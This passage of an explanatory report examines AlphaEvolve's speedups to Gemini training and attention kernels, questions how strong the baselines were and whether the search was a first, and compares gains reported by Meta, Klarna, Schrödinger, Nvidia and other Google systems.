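AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, but for inference (producing answers with a trained model) rather than training. Novikov and colleagues chose a configuration of FlashAttention, the most common way to implement attention, from a model that Google runs at scale on GPUs.

Here AlphaEvolve directly edited code generated by a compiler called XLA. Google's engineers write the attention kernel and the code around it in JAX, and XLA translates the program through a series of intermediate versions, each with more detail about how the hardware should run it. Engineers normally look at these versions only for debugging, and XLA had already optimized them heavily before AlphaEvolve edited them. Improving how a program accesses memory or schedules its calculations at this level can make it faster.

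An edit of this kind can easily make the result wrong, unlike a new block size. The evaluator ran each candidate and the original code on the same random inputs and compared their outputs. Random inputs can miss a mistake that shows up only in rare cases, such as when one value is unusually large, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. If both figures refer to speed, the whole module took between 13% and 24% less time. The exact reduction depends on each part's original share of the running time, which Novikov and colleagues do not report.

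The result covers a single configuration. Compiler output depends on the program and the chip, so changing either could produce new code without AlphaEvolve's edits. Novikov and colleagues suggest building such improvements into compilers, but they do not report that Google deployed this one. Their blog post announcing AlphaEvolve gives the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5%, which sounds like a best case, while the white paper reports 32% for the chosen configuration.

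### What Google did not disclose

Novikov and colleagues do not say which Gemini model's training became 1% faster, or which generation of TPU was used. They publish the short scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers, but not the tiling rule, so outsiders can't run the tiling rule or tell whether it is simple enough for an engineer to follow easily.

Novikov and colleagues also don't report how many shapes they collected or whether the 23% comes from the half held out from the search. If the rule had gained 30% on the shapes used in the search and 16% on the others, the average over both halves would also be 23%, but the 16% would better predict how the rule would do on a new model. It is also not known how much the result would vary if Google ran the search again. The researchers repeated their searches three times for two mathematical problems and showed the spread,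 but they report nothing similar for the kernel.

The cost of the search is missing too. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, said the system needed too much computing power for the company to offer it for free.

Testing a kernel, though, may well have taken little compute. If the search tried 2,000 rules on 100 shapes and each test took five seconds, it would have used about 280 TPU-hours. One percent of the 17-day Llama 3 run described earlier is about 77,000 chip-hours, so the saving from one such run would exceed the compute used by the search even if this guess were a hundred times too low.

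The white paper and the blog post differ on how much engineering time the search saved. According to the white paper, it replaced "several months" of dedicated engineering effort with days of automated experiments. In the blog post, Novikov and colleagues write of "weeks" of expert effort. Going from three months to three days would be a thirtyfold reduction, while going from three weeks to three days would be only sevenfold. Neither account describes how anyone measured the time, and it isn't clear whether the days include setting up the search. Both accounts give the same 23% and 1% figures, which Google Cloud repeats in its description of AlphaEvolve.

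Google has been more open about another use of AlphaEvolve. When Gorantala and colleagues used it on encryption code, they named the chip, a TPU v5e, and gave the running times before and after. One operation went from 4,874 to 3,754 microseconds and another from 6,340 to 5,359. They attribute the first gain mainly to splitting an array in two, which led the compiler to use the chip's registers better in one stage of the operation. That stage's share of the running time fell from 12% to 4%. Readers can use these figures to check the explanation, which nobody outside Google can do for the Gemini kernel. The stage accounts for only about two-fifths of the time saved, so something else must have improved as well.

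Early on, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that she would remain skeptical of the reported results until a broader community had tested the system.

### Were the baselines weak?

If Google's old tiling rule was poor, the 23% improvement is weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve compares with a good engineer, because percentage gains are easy to get from bad code.

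The 1% saving is real however good or bad the old rule was, because Google would otherwise have kept using that rule. Google's own experts had written it, for a kernel the company considered important. The held-back shapes guard against a different problem, that the new rule was good only on the examples used to find it.

A gap of this size can also arise with a careful baseline. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* compares kernels for one matrix shape on a recent Nvidia GPU. Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS, reached 63.4% of the chip's peak speed. The best of many kernels from another Nvidia collection, chosen by timing them on that shape, reached 69.3%. Tuning for a single shape therefore improved speed by about 9% over a widely used professional library. A hand-written rule that has to cover many shapes could plausibly lose more than that on some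 of them.

The gap is probably wider on new hardware. Srinidhi N and colleagues built a library that picks block sizes separately for each shape. It only matched the best existing libraries on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but it clearly beat them on the newer Zen 6 because engineers had not yet tuned those libraries for that chip. Google said it automated the work partly to get fast kernels sooner on emerging hardware. If the Gemini kernel ran on a fairly new TPU, part of the 23% may be a gain engineers would have found themselves some months later.

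A comparison with the best possible block sizes would settle the question. Novikov and colleagues do not provide one, but Srinidhi N and colleagues do for their CPUs. They used OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to evolve a tiling rule over 100 iterations, starting from six seed programs. They scored the candidates with a mathematical model that predicts how long a multiplication will take. To find an optimum for comparison, they used the same model to search exhaustively through the plausible block sizes for each shape.

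The evolved rule's choices were at most 1.94% slower than that optimum, and the rule found them 18,851 times as fast as the exhaustive search. The 1.94% figure is based on predicted times, and the predictions are not perfect. When the team timed some of the model's highest-ranked options on real processors, the top choice was the fastest for only 63% of the shapes, although it came within 5% of the peak for 89%. Still, the experiment suggests that an evolved rule can get most of the benefit of tuning each shape separately. For the Gemini kernel, it remains unknown how close either the new rule or the old one comes to the optimum.

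The objection applies more strongly to the attention result. Google mainly uses TPUs, but this kernel ran on GPUs, and specialists elsewhere have spent years tuning FlashAttention for GPUs. Novikov and colleagues compare their version only with code from Google's own compiler. The 32% speedup therefore measures how much that code could be improved, and the edited kernel may still be slower than the best ones available for the same GPU.

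## Was this the first automated search over machine learning code at frontier scale?

Google did not quite make this claim. Novikov and colleagues call the Gemini deployment only "a novel instance" of the model optimizing its own training. The stronger claim, that AlphaEvolve was the first automated search over open-ended machine learning code at frontier scale, combines four tests:

1. Was the search automated? A program has to propose the candidates, score them and choose which to build on. People may set it up and tidy the winner afterwards.
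2. Was the code open-ended? The search has to be able to write programs that are not on a list of options its designers drew up.
3. Was it machine learning code, meaning code that defines or carries out training?
4. Did a frontier training run use the result?

Searches can be open-ended to different degrees. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), which describes a newer system for designing optimizers, unrestricted code search produces many invalid or fragile programs, while a narrow search space is easy to check but yields only variants of known methods. The third test can also be read loosely or strictly. A kernel counts as machine learning code under the loose reading, but the strict reading includes only the model, the optimizer and the rest of the training method.

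### Searches for new learning methods

The most open-ended of the earlier searches is probably *AutoML-Zero*, which Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built at Google to evolve complete learning algorithms. Each candidate starts with three empty functions: one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer. Mutations insert or delete an instruction, change one of an instruction's arguments or randomize a whole function. The 65 available operations are roughly high-school mathematics applied to numbers, vectors and matrices. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every machine learning concept.

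Evolution nevertheless produced a two-layer neural network, including the code that computes its gradients. For that experiment, the researchers had limited the search to operations such a network needs and fixed the length of the functions. They removed these restrictions in a second experiment, where the task was to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny photographs. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model.

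Good programs are extremely rare in such a general search space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, random search found only one acceptable algorithm in about 10 million. AutoML-Zero used tiny evaluation tasks, so one processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms per second. At that rate, the 10,000 processes in the photograph experiment would evaluate 9 to 43 trillion programs in five days. This approach can't extend to large models, where a single evaluation takes minutes or hours. The instruction set also couldn't express convolution, a standard part of image models. AutoML-Zero passes the first three tests, including the strict version of the third, but clearly fails the fourth.

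Some of the same researchers then aimed at something Google could use. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved only the optimizer, starting from AdamW. A candidate was a list of statements of any length, built from 45 mathematical functions. The winner, after simplification, is Lion. If g is the gradient, m a running average of past gradients and w the parameters, one step of Lion is

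u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g,

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The sign function replaces each number with +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount. Lion keeps one running average, while AdamW keeps two. At 4 bytes per number, that saves 280 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The search took about 3,000 days of TPU v2 time. Each test was a proxy run of at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Many candidates improved on the proxy runs but got worse on larger ones, so the researchers put promising programs through a series of larger tests and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline. The resulting program still contained an arcsine, a clipping step and a hyperbolic cosine, which the researchers removed by hand because none of them helped.

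Lion is the hardest of these cases to judge on the fourth test. Google deployed it in the model that predicts clicks on search ads, and also used it to train BASIC-L, an image-and-text model. BASIC-L classified 88.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on that task, two percentage points above the previous record. Training it was arguably a frontier run by the standards of computer vision at the time.

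The results for language models were weaker. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and saw no difference in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) between Lion and the optimizer Adafactor. Lion did slightly better on average across benchmarks (61.7 against 61.3 on language understanding for the largest model), but the researchers consider perplexity arguably more reliable. The largest run took about 1.35 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is roughly 1/470 of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a year later. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, warns that optimizers found on small tasks need especially careful validation at other sizes.

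### A language model designs networks

AutoML-Zero and the Lion search both relied on random mutation. *EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023), which was done largely at Google DeepMind, replaced it with a language model two years before AlphaEvolve. Its search could propose any neural network design that can be written in Python.

The researchers gave a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM two earlier designs as parents, with their sizes and accuracies. They asked for a design 10% smaller than the smaller parent, with a target accuracy 2% above the better parent's. A search ran for 10 rounds, with 10 prompts per round and 16 replies per prompt, for 1,600 designs in all. Between rounds, the researchers trained a short prefix for the prompt on the designs they had not picked as parents.

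The evaluator trained each network and scored it by multiplying its error by its size, with lower scores being better. A tiny network could score well while predicting badly, so the evaluator rejected any design whose error exceeded a threshold.

One task was to classify sequences of 40 numbers, with 4,000 training examples. The other was a set of 30 exercises in which networks learn to imitate classical algorithms, such as sorting. The evolved designs beat the best existing network on 21 of the 30. EvoPrompting uses the same basic method as AlphaEvolve and passes the first three tests, but it was never used on a model close to frontier scale. It also left the optimizer and its settings unchanged.

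This shows that, leaving scale aside, AlphaEvolve was not the first automated search over open-ended machine learning code, even among searches that use a language model.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

People often describe two earlier DeepMind systems as AlphaEvolve's predecessors. Both learned through trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning, rather than using a language model to rewrite code.

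AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It found a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Its output was a list of multiplications and additions, which is far more limited than a program. Novikov and colleagues place it among systems restricted to a single problem. A faster multiplication method could in principle speed up training, but it would be general mathematics rather than machine learning code.

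AlphaDev (2023) did write programs, by playing a one-player game in which each move adds a machine instruction and the reward depends on whether the program is correct and how fast it runs. It found sorting routines up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted them, and Google estimates that computers run AlphaDev's sorting and hashing code trillions of times a day. Machine-discovered code was therefore in very wide use before AlphaEvolve existed, but AlphaDev's code had nothing to do with training.

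### Tuners already at work on training code

Automatic kernel tuners are a more serious challenge to the claim, because they work on the same kind of problem as the Gemini experiment. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) describes a compiler that separates what an operation computes from how a chip carries it out. The programmer writes a formula, and TVM searches for a good schedule, which sets the order of the calculations and the movement of data.

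Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, for example, takes three nested loops of 1,024 steps. A schedule can split each loop into 128 groups of 8, change the order of the loops and keep some blocks in fast memory. These changes affect the result only through rounding. A statistical model trained on earlier timings predicts which schedules are worth running. TVM made models run 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as existing software with hand-optimized libraries, and several large companies were using it in production by 2018. But it could only combine transformations that its designers had supplied, so it fails the test of open-endedness.

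Google built similar tools for its own chips and compiler:

- *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) reports an experiment in which a trained neural network took over the choice of block sizes from the compiler's hand-written model. It did about as well on most test programs, slowed a few by several percent and would have sped up one translation model by 20%.
- Phothilimthana, Sabne and colleagues (2021), in *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers*, tuned block sizes together with other compiler decisions, with evolutionary search as one of the available methods. Across 150 training and inference models, programs ran 5% faster on average and up to 2.4 times as fast.
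- Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2023), in *TpuGraphs*, report that a block-size tuner worked every day on the most heavily used kernels in Google's data centers and saved about 2% of all TPU computing time.

The 2% is twice the percentage that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini, and it applies to all of Google's TPU work rather than one family of models. The method was also much simpler. Kernels in the TpuGraphs collection have an average of 1,842 block-size settings, few enough for the tuner to try them all. In production, a learned model first picks the most promising settings, which makes the search about 20 times faster.

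*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five years of developing and operating the system that grew out of this work. The system collects the computations that Google's training jobs run, tunes the ones that use the most resources and feeds the best settings back without any action by the jobs' owners. It tunes about 70% of TPU training jobs daily. Better block sizes speed up individual operations by 10–25% on average, similar to AlphaEvolve's 23%. For compiler options, a genetic-style algorithm searches about 137 billion (2³⁷) combinations.

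Gemini probably benefited, since the system starts with the most resource-intensive computations and Gemini is Google's flagship model. If so, automated search had improved frontier training before AlphaEvolve. But like TVM, these tuners choose among settings that engineers have defined rather than writing new code.

### AlphaEvolve against the same tests

| Search | Automated? | Open-ended code? | Machine learning code? | Frontier training run? |
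|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM (2018) | Yes | No | Kernels | Unknown |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Yes | Yes | Whole learning method | No |
| Google's compiler tuners (from about 2020) | Yes | No | Kernels and compiler settings | Probably |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Yes | No | No | No known use |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Yes | Partly | No | No known use |
| Lion (2023) | Mostly | Partly | Optimizer | Arguably in vision, not in language |
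| EvoPrompting (2023) | Yes | Yes | Model design | No |
| AlphaEvolve's Gemini rule (2025) | Yes | In form, but with a narrow task | Block sizes for one kernel | Yes |

The case for "first" depends on the last row, the only one with a clear yes for the frontier run and at least a qualified yes in every other column. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files, Gemini is a frontier model, and Google put the result into production. The rule it evolved is also a program that applies to new shapes, whereas a tuner returns a setting for only one shape.

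The freedom to write any code arguably mattered little here. Suppose a rule has to cover 100 shapes, with 1,842 possible settings for each. The choice for one shape doesn't affect the speed of another, so a tuner could find the best setting for all 100 with 184,200 separate measurements, even though there are more than 10³²⁶ ways to assign settings to shapes. At five seconds per measurement, that is about 256 TPU-hours. The difficult part is finding a compact rule that also works on new shapes, which is a real programming problem but a much smaller one than designing an optimizer or a network. If machine learning code is defined strictly, AlphaEvolve's Gemini result fails the third test, which AutoML-Zero, Lion and EvoPrompting all pass.

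The system's generality is also in dispute. A few weeks after the announcement, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) to a *Nature* headline that called it a "general-purpose" science AI. He wrote that even within mathematical AI, it can address only a "remarkably narrow" range of problems, because it needs problems that a program can solve and score.

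Davis found the 1% saving on Gemini impressive, though he said Google had published too little for an in-depth evaluation. The number and variety of problems also impressed him, especially compared with AlphaTensor, which DeepMind had been unable to extend beyond matrix multiplication. He called the drop from millions of samples in FunSearch to thousands in AlphaEvolve remarkable and unexpected.

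Davis questioned how much of the success came from the people running AlphaEvolve. The system has many settings, and the white paper doesn't say how many configurations the team tried or how much human time each result took, so he thought it was unclear how well the system works "out of the box". Georgiev and colleagues reported short set-up times, which partly addresses this concern for mathematics, but nobody has published a set-up time for the Gemini kernel.

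Davis questioned whether AlphaEvolve had ever evolved anything other than Python. That objection seems mistaken, since the white paper describes edits to a TPU circuit in the hardware language Verilog and to the compiler's internal code for attention. His main point still holds, because each of those tasks needed an automatic way to check and score the result.

Any claim to be first also depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic or another team at Google could have used a language model the same way earlier without announcing it.

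The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. AlphaEvolve is the first publicly documented case in which an evolutionary search, using a language model to rewrite ordinary source code, produced a change that a developer used in training a frontier language model. The change was a rule for choosing block sizes in one kernel and did not alter the learning method.

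## What training gains have other systems and companies reported?

Other companies have reported larger gains than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on training Gemini. Meta got over 25% more training throughput for an advertising model, the payments company Klarna doubled its throughput, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, trained its models about four times as fast. However, none of these gains was on a frontier language model, and some of the searches started from much less polished code than Google's.

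### Faster training at Meta, Klarna and Schrödinger

Meta's main problem is the number of kernels it needs. The company runs Nvidia and AMD GPUs alongside MTIA, a line of chips it designs itself, and a kernel written for one chip may run badly or not at all on another. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's system for generating kernels, says an expert needs two to eight weeks to tune one kernel for one platform. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months, and experts must then redo much of that work.

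A new chip lacks some kernels. Meta's ads models use more than 200 different operations to prepare raw data, and if the chip has no kernel for one of them, separate CPU servers may have to do the preparation. With separate servers, 99% of requests to one production model finished within 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 milliseconds without them.

KernelEvolve arranges its candidate programs in a tree and uses several search methods, including evolutionary ones, to decide which branch to extend. A new candidate can build on its parent's history, borrow from its siblings or start afresh when the search is stuck. The MTIA chip is proprietary, so no public language model has learned from its code, and the system looks up the relevant manuals during the search. If a kernel is waiting for memory, for example, the next prompt includes documentation on the chip's memory. A search covers hundreds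 of candidates. According to Meta, each one has to match a reference implementation bit for bit, and the evaluator times it on input shapes from production.

The resulting kernels raised the training throughput of an unnamed ads model on MTIA by more than 25%, which cuts training time by at least 20%. On Nvidia GPUs, they raised the inference throughput of another ads model, Andromeda, by more than 60%. Meta made both measurements. The Andromeda baseline sounds strong, since it already used an optimizing compiler and Nvidia's own libraries. Meta doesn't describe the training baseline, which may have included kernels that nobody had found time to tune.

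Either way, Meta must have replaced a large part of the training code. If the new kernels ran twice as fast as the old ones, for example, the old ones must have taken 40% of each training step for the saving to be 20%.

Klarna used AlphaEvolve itself, which Google now sells as a cloud service. Google's servers propose the candidates, while the evaluator runs on the customer's machines and sends back only the scores. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers as saying they doubled the throughput of one of the company's largest training pipelines and also improved the model. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, an average of one every five minutes. Unless Klarna ran many evaluations at once, each must have been a short proxy run.

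Klarna's main safeguard was reproducibility. Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a speaker page for the data scientist who led the project, mentions "production determinism constraints" and describes models trained on billions of payment events. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* calls the requirement bit-exact reproducibility, meaning that if Klarna trains the same model twice, every number has to come out the same. This limits speed because GPUs often run fastest when they add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, which makes the rounding vary from run to run.

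Although training is reproducible, the new program must produce a different model from the old one, because the quality improved. Klarna's engineers mention "deep architectural rewrites", which could refer to the structure of the code or the design of the model. If the search reduced the computation the model needs, part of the doubling is an algorithmic gain rather than a systems gain. Klarna has not said what the rewrites were, so outsiders cannot separate the two. InfoQ also notes that every performance figure in Google's announcement comes from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

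Schrödinger's case has the clearest baseline, which was slow code. The company trains neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, which lets chemists simulate molecules much faster than with quantum mechanics. *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) identifies the main bottleneck as the Ewald summation, a standard method for adding up long-range forces. Schrödinger's version often used simple loops, which process one item at a time and leave most of a parallel chip idle. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with batches of matrix multiplications.

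The evaluator scored each candidate by the inverse of its running time. Candidates also had to pass a full test suite, including simulations of disordered water. At first, 40 of 5,000 evaluations produced a program that was both correct and faster than the baseline. With the batched approach, more than 60% did. The score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30.

Sanu and Nawalgaria report a fourfold speedup in both training and inference, which is hard to reconcile with that score. A rise from 7.9 to 30 is a speedup of about 3.8. If the Ewald summation took half of the training time and became 3.8 times as fast, training as a whole would be only about 1.6 times as fast. A fourfold speedup of the whole run would require the summation to have taken practically all of the time, or something else to have become faster too. That could be the code that lists each atom's neighbors, which Schrödinger had named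 as a second bottleneck. The score may also cover more than the summation. Otherwise, the "4x" describes one function rather than the whole training run.

### Kernels that experts had already tuned

Chen and colleagues at Nvidia tested their coding agent, AVO, against two attention kernels on the company's B200 GPU: the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and FlashAttention-4, the latest open-source version. Both had taken months of manual work on this generation of chips, which made them much stronger baselines than Schrödinger's loops.

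After a week of searching, the agent's best kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 on causal attention. Most language models use this kind of attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. On non-causal attention, the kernel was about 2% faster than cuDNN for long texts, and the difference for shorter ones was within measurement noise.

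One improvement came from removing a check. Attention kernels work through a text in blocks and keep a running maximum, and when the maximum changes, they have to rescale the results so far. An early version of the agent's kernel checked whether rescaling was necessary. The agent removed the check and had the kernel multiply every time, by 1 if the maximum hadn't changed. The extra multiplications took less time than the check, which had made groups of threads wait for one another. This made non-causal attention 8.1% faster and causal attention 1.6% faster than in the previous version. In developing the kernel, the agent could draw on Nvidia's programming guides and the source code of FlashAttention-4.

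Incorrect kernels scored zero, and the team repeated each of the main measurements ten times. They also tested the final kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and attention type, most of which the search had not used. On average it was 10% faster than cuDNN, which it beat in 68 of the 80 combinations, and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4, which it beat in 74. The gain therefore holds up on new combinations, but its size varies between them. The lead over cuDNN was largest, at more than 20%, for very long texts in large batches.

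On other tasks, the agent often failed to beat the reference code. In shorter searches on the older H100, it produced kernels for three types of attention used in inference. One kernel was faster than the benchmark's reference on 60.4% of the workloads, and another on only 10.5%.

Even the best of these results would save little in training. Chen and colleagues tuned only attention's forward pass, which requires less arithmetic than its backward pass. If forward attention took, say, 5% of a training step, making it 3.5% faster would shorten the step by less than 0.2%.

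Google's results on its own chips look far larger. *DuoDiscover* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels 2.68 times as fast as production TPU kernels. A follow-up, *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026), adapts the method to designing the part of a processor that fetches data before a program needs it. Agents write both the candidate designs and quick tests, called yardsticks, that predict how a candidate will perform in the slow official test.

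In the follow-up, the agents screened roughly 19,800 candidates with yardsticks over about 13 days. They sent 1,521 to a test that took two to four hours and only 22 to the official test, which took more than a day. Running the official test on every candidate would have taken about half a million hours instead of about 600.

A quick test can mislead, so Kon and colleagues checked their medium-length test on eight designs whose official results they knew. Simulating a shorter stretch of each workload kept the designs in nearly the same order, but simulating fewer workloads changed which one ranked first. As a further safeguard, the original DuoDiscover treated differences below about 1% as noise. That threshold makes sense for software timed on real machines, but it would also discard many gains as small as Nvidia's.

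A production kernel has not necessarily been tuned by an expert for the chip and shapes in the test, and this greatly affects the measured speedup. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system and compares its kernels with two baselines. On eight production kernels, MaxKernel's versions were 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, while human-written kernels for the same operations were 2.02 times as fast as the reference code. MaxKernel's versions were therefore about 15% faster than the human-written ones.

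MaxKernel's agents plan, write, test and tune a kernel in repeated rounds. They had no access to hand-tuned kernels, and the system fixed its correctness tests before the search began so that the agents could not change them. On a wider set of 50 operations, the most successful setup ran five searches of five rounds each and kept the fastest correct kernel. The average speedup over Google's compiler was 1.62. For 16 of the 50 operations, the search found nothing faster than what the compiler already produced. (Wang and colleagues count these as a speedup of 1, since users can simply keep the compiler's version.)

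Rankings in this field change within weeks. DuoDiscover also claimed first place on SOL-ExecBench, a public benchmark of kernels for the B200. By November 11, 2026, the system described in *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) led three of the benchmark's boards. Its kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference code, and the benchmark's website had confirmed that they were correct. Most of the other results here come only from tests by the companies that built or used the systems. Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search, not the number of agents.

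### Google's scheduler, chips and compilers

Some of Google's other uses of AlphaEvolve affect the cost of training less directly. The largest is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and a good rule avoids creating such leftovers. Suppose a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory. The rule that Novikov and colleagues published gives the machine a score of

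−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly.

For example, a job might need 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On one with 5 processors and 32 gigabytes free, c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The rule picks the first machine, which leaves 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free for another job of the same size. The second would have had 24 gigabytes left but only one processor.

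The evaluator tested candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. Google then checked the winner on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and deployed it. Measurements across the company's data centers show that it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing resources. That could save more computing than the Gemini kernel, since 0.7% of Google's computing is more than 1% of Gemini's training unless that training uses over 70% of Google's computing. The comparison is loose, though, because the rule is based on processors and memory, while training mainly needs accelerators.

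AlphaEvolve's first reported change to a TPU was a modest one that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. According to Novikov and colleagues, the software that turns such designs into physical circuits had independently found the same saving. In their more enthusiastic May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's first year, they quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. They don't say whether this is the same circuit or how much speed, area or power it saves.

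The review describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design and repeats the claims about Klarna and Schrödinger. Neither the review nor the July announcement of the cloud service gives a newer figure for Gemini, so the latest in Google's accounts of AlphaEvolve is still the 1% from Google DeepMind (2025). Google may have found further savings since then without publishing them.

The best record of the search doing less well comes from work on compilers. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for a developers' meeting, describes using AlphaEvolve to write rules for LLVM, a widely used compiler, and XLA, which compiles Google's training code. One LLVM rule decides when to copy a function's code into the place that calls it. When the goal was a smaller program, AlphaEvolve's rule beat a human-written one by 5.23% after a day and a half, with about 143 lines of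 code instead of 2,115.

The same decision also affects how fast a program runs, and here the search came close to the existing rule but did not beat it. Its first attempts made the test program 33% slower than the human-written rule did, and its final one was still 0.2% slower. A rule for assigning values to the processor's registers improved from 0.55% slower to 0.15% slower. The team describes both results as on par with the manual rules. Such results might save a compiler engineer months of work, but they don't save computing time.

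The XLA experiments are closer to AI training. In one, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for replacing groups of operations with more efficient equivalents. The result was 7% better than with manual rules, but that figure is a model's prediction, not a measurement on a chip. In the other, AlphaEvolve worked on splitting models across many chips, using problems from a contest that Google had held for researchers. Its solution ranked fourth when compared with the entries of the 20 teams. As of the October 2025 slides, the team had not tested either result in the full compiler.

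In a similar example from processor design, Google's ArchAgent v2, which builds on AlphaEvolve, evolved a component that fetches data early. It beat the winner of a design championship on tests with one processor core, but did about 1.3% worse than that human design with four cores sharing a cache. Kon and colleagues attribute this to slow simulations, which had led the earlier system to add four-core tests only in its last stage. Their own search included four-core tests from the start, and its overall gain was 9.2%, compared with 3.5% for the human winner. A mediocre result can therefore be due to how people set up the search rather than the limits of the method.

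### Why reported gains range from 1% to 100%

To make the gains comparable, the table also converts them into time saved.

| Case | Baseline | Reported gain | Time saved | One kernel or the whole run? | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini training | Rule written by Google's experts | 1% less training time | 1% | Whole run | Google |
| Meta ads model, training | Not described | Over 25% more throughput | Over 20% | Whole run | Meta |
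| Meta ads model, inference | Compiler and Nvidia's libraries | Over 60% more throughput | Over 37% | Whole model, but no training | Meta |
| Klarna | Existing training pipeline | Twice the throughput | 50% | Whole run, possibly with a changed model | Klarna |
| Schrödinger | Simple loops | About 4 times as fast | 75% | Reportedly the whole run | Schrödinger and Google |
| AVO, causal attention | Nvidia's cuDNN | 0.4–3.5% faster | 0.4–3.4% | One kernel, forward pass only | Nvidia |
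| MaxKernel | Human-written TPU kernels | 15% faster | 13% | Separate kernels | Google |
| DuoDiscover | Production TPU kernels | 2.68 times as fast | 63% | Separate kernels | Google |
| CompoundingKernel | Benchmark's reference code | 4.4 times as fast | 77% | Separate kernels | Dumoulin, on a public benchmark |
| Job scheduling | Google's previous rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | None directly | All data centers | Google |
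| XLA rewriting rule | Manual rules | 7% better | Unknown | Predicted cost only | Google |

Much of the variation in reported gains comes from the baselines. Nvidia's experiments show this clearly, because the agent, the language model and the seven-day budget stayed the same while the target changed. The agent gained at most 3.5% over cuDNN's attention kernel in the main tests. It cut the running time by about 5% compared with Nvidia's library for triangle attention, an operation used in predicting protein structures. But its kernel for Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention, was up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in a popular open-source library. Fewer engineers have worked on that operation, and for a shorter time. Untuned code leaves even more room for improvement. Some of Meta's generated kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions.

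The share of the run that a figure covers matters just as much. The Gemini kernel took an estimated 5.3% of training time. If DuoDiscover's speedup of 2.68 applied to a kernel with that share, the whole run would be only 3.3% shorter. By contrast, the code that Klarna sped up must have taken more than half of its training time. To achieve such a gain, a search has to work on a dominant bottleneck or on many parts of the program at once.

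The largest frontier runs offer few opportunities of that kind. Their developers have strong reasons to find any single piece of code that wastes a large share of a run's time, and Google had used automatic tuners to improve block sizes and compiler settings for years before AlphaEvolve. A company with a smaller team and an unusual model is more likely to have a slow loop in its training code. Klarna's 100% and Schrödinger's fourfold speedups are therefore poor guides to what the next Gemini would gain.

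New hardware is the most likely exception. When a developer moves to a new chip, even a frontier run may start with kernels that are not yet well optimized, and a search could then save much more than 1%.

The typical gain is probably smaller than the published ones, because a company whose search found nothing has little reason to write about it. Google's July announcement, for example, lists satisfied customers. The compiler slides are valuable because they report the ties and the fourth place as well as the wins.

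## Can code search improve the learning method as well as the speed of the code?

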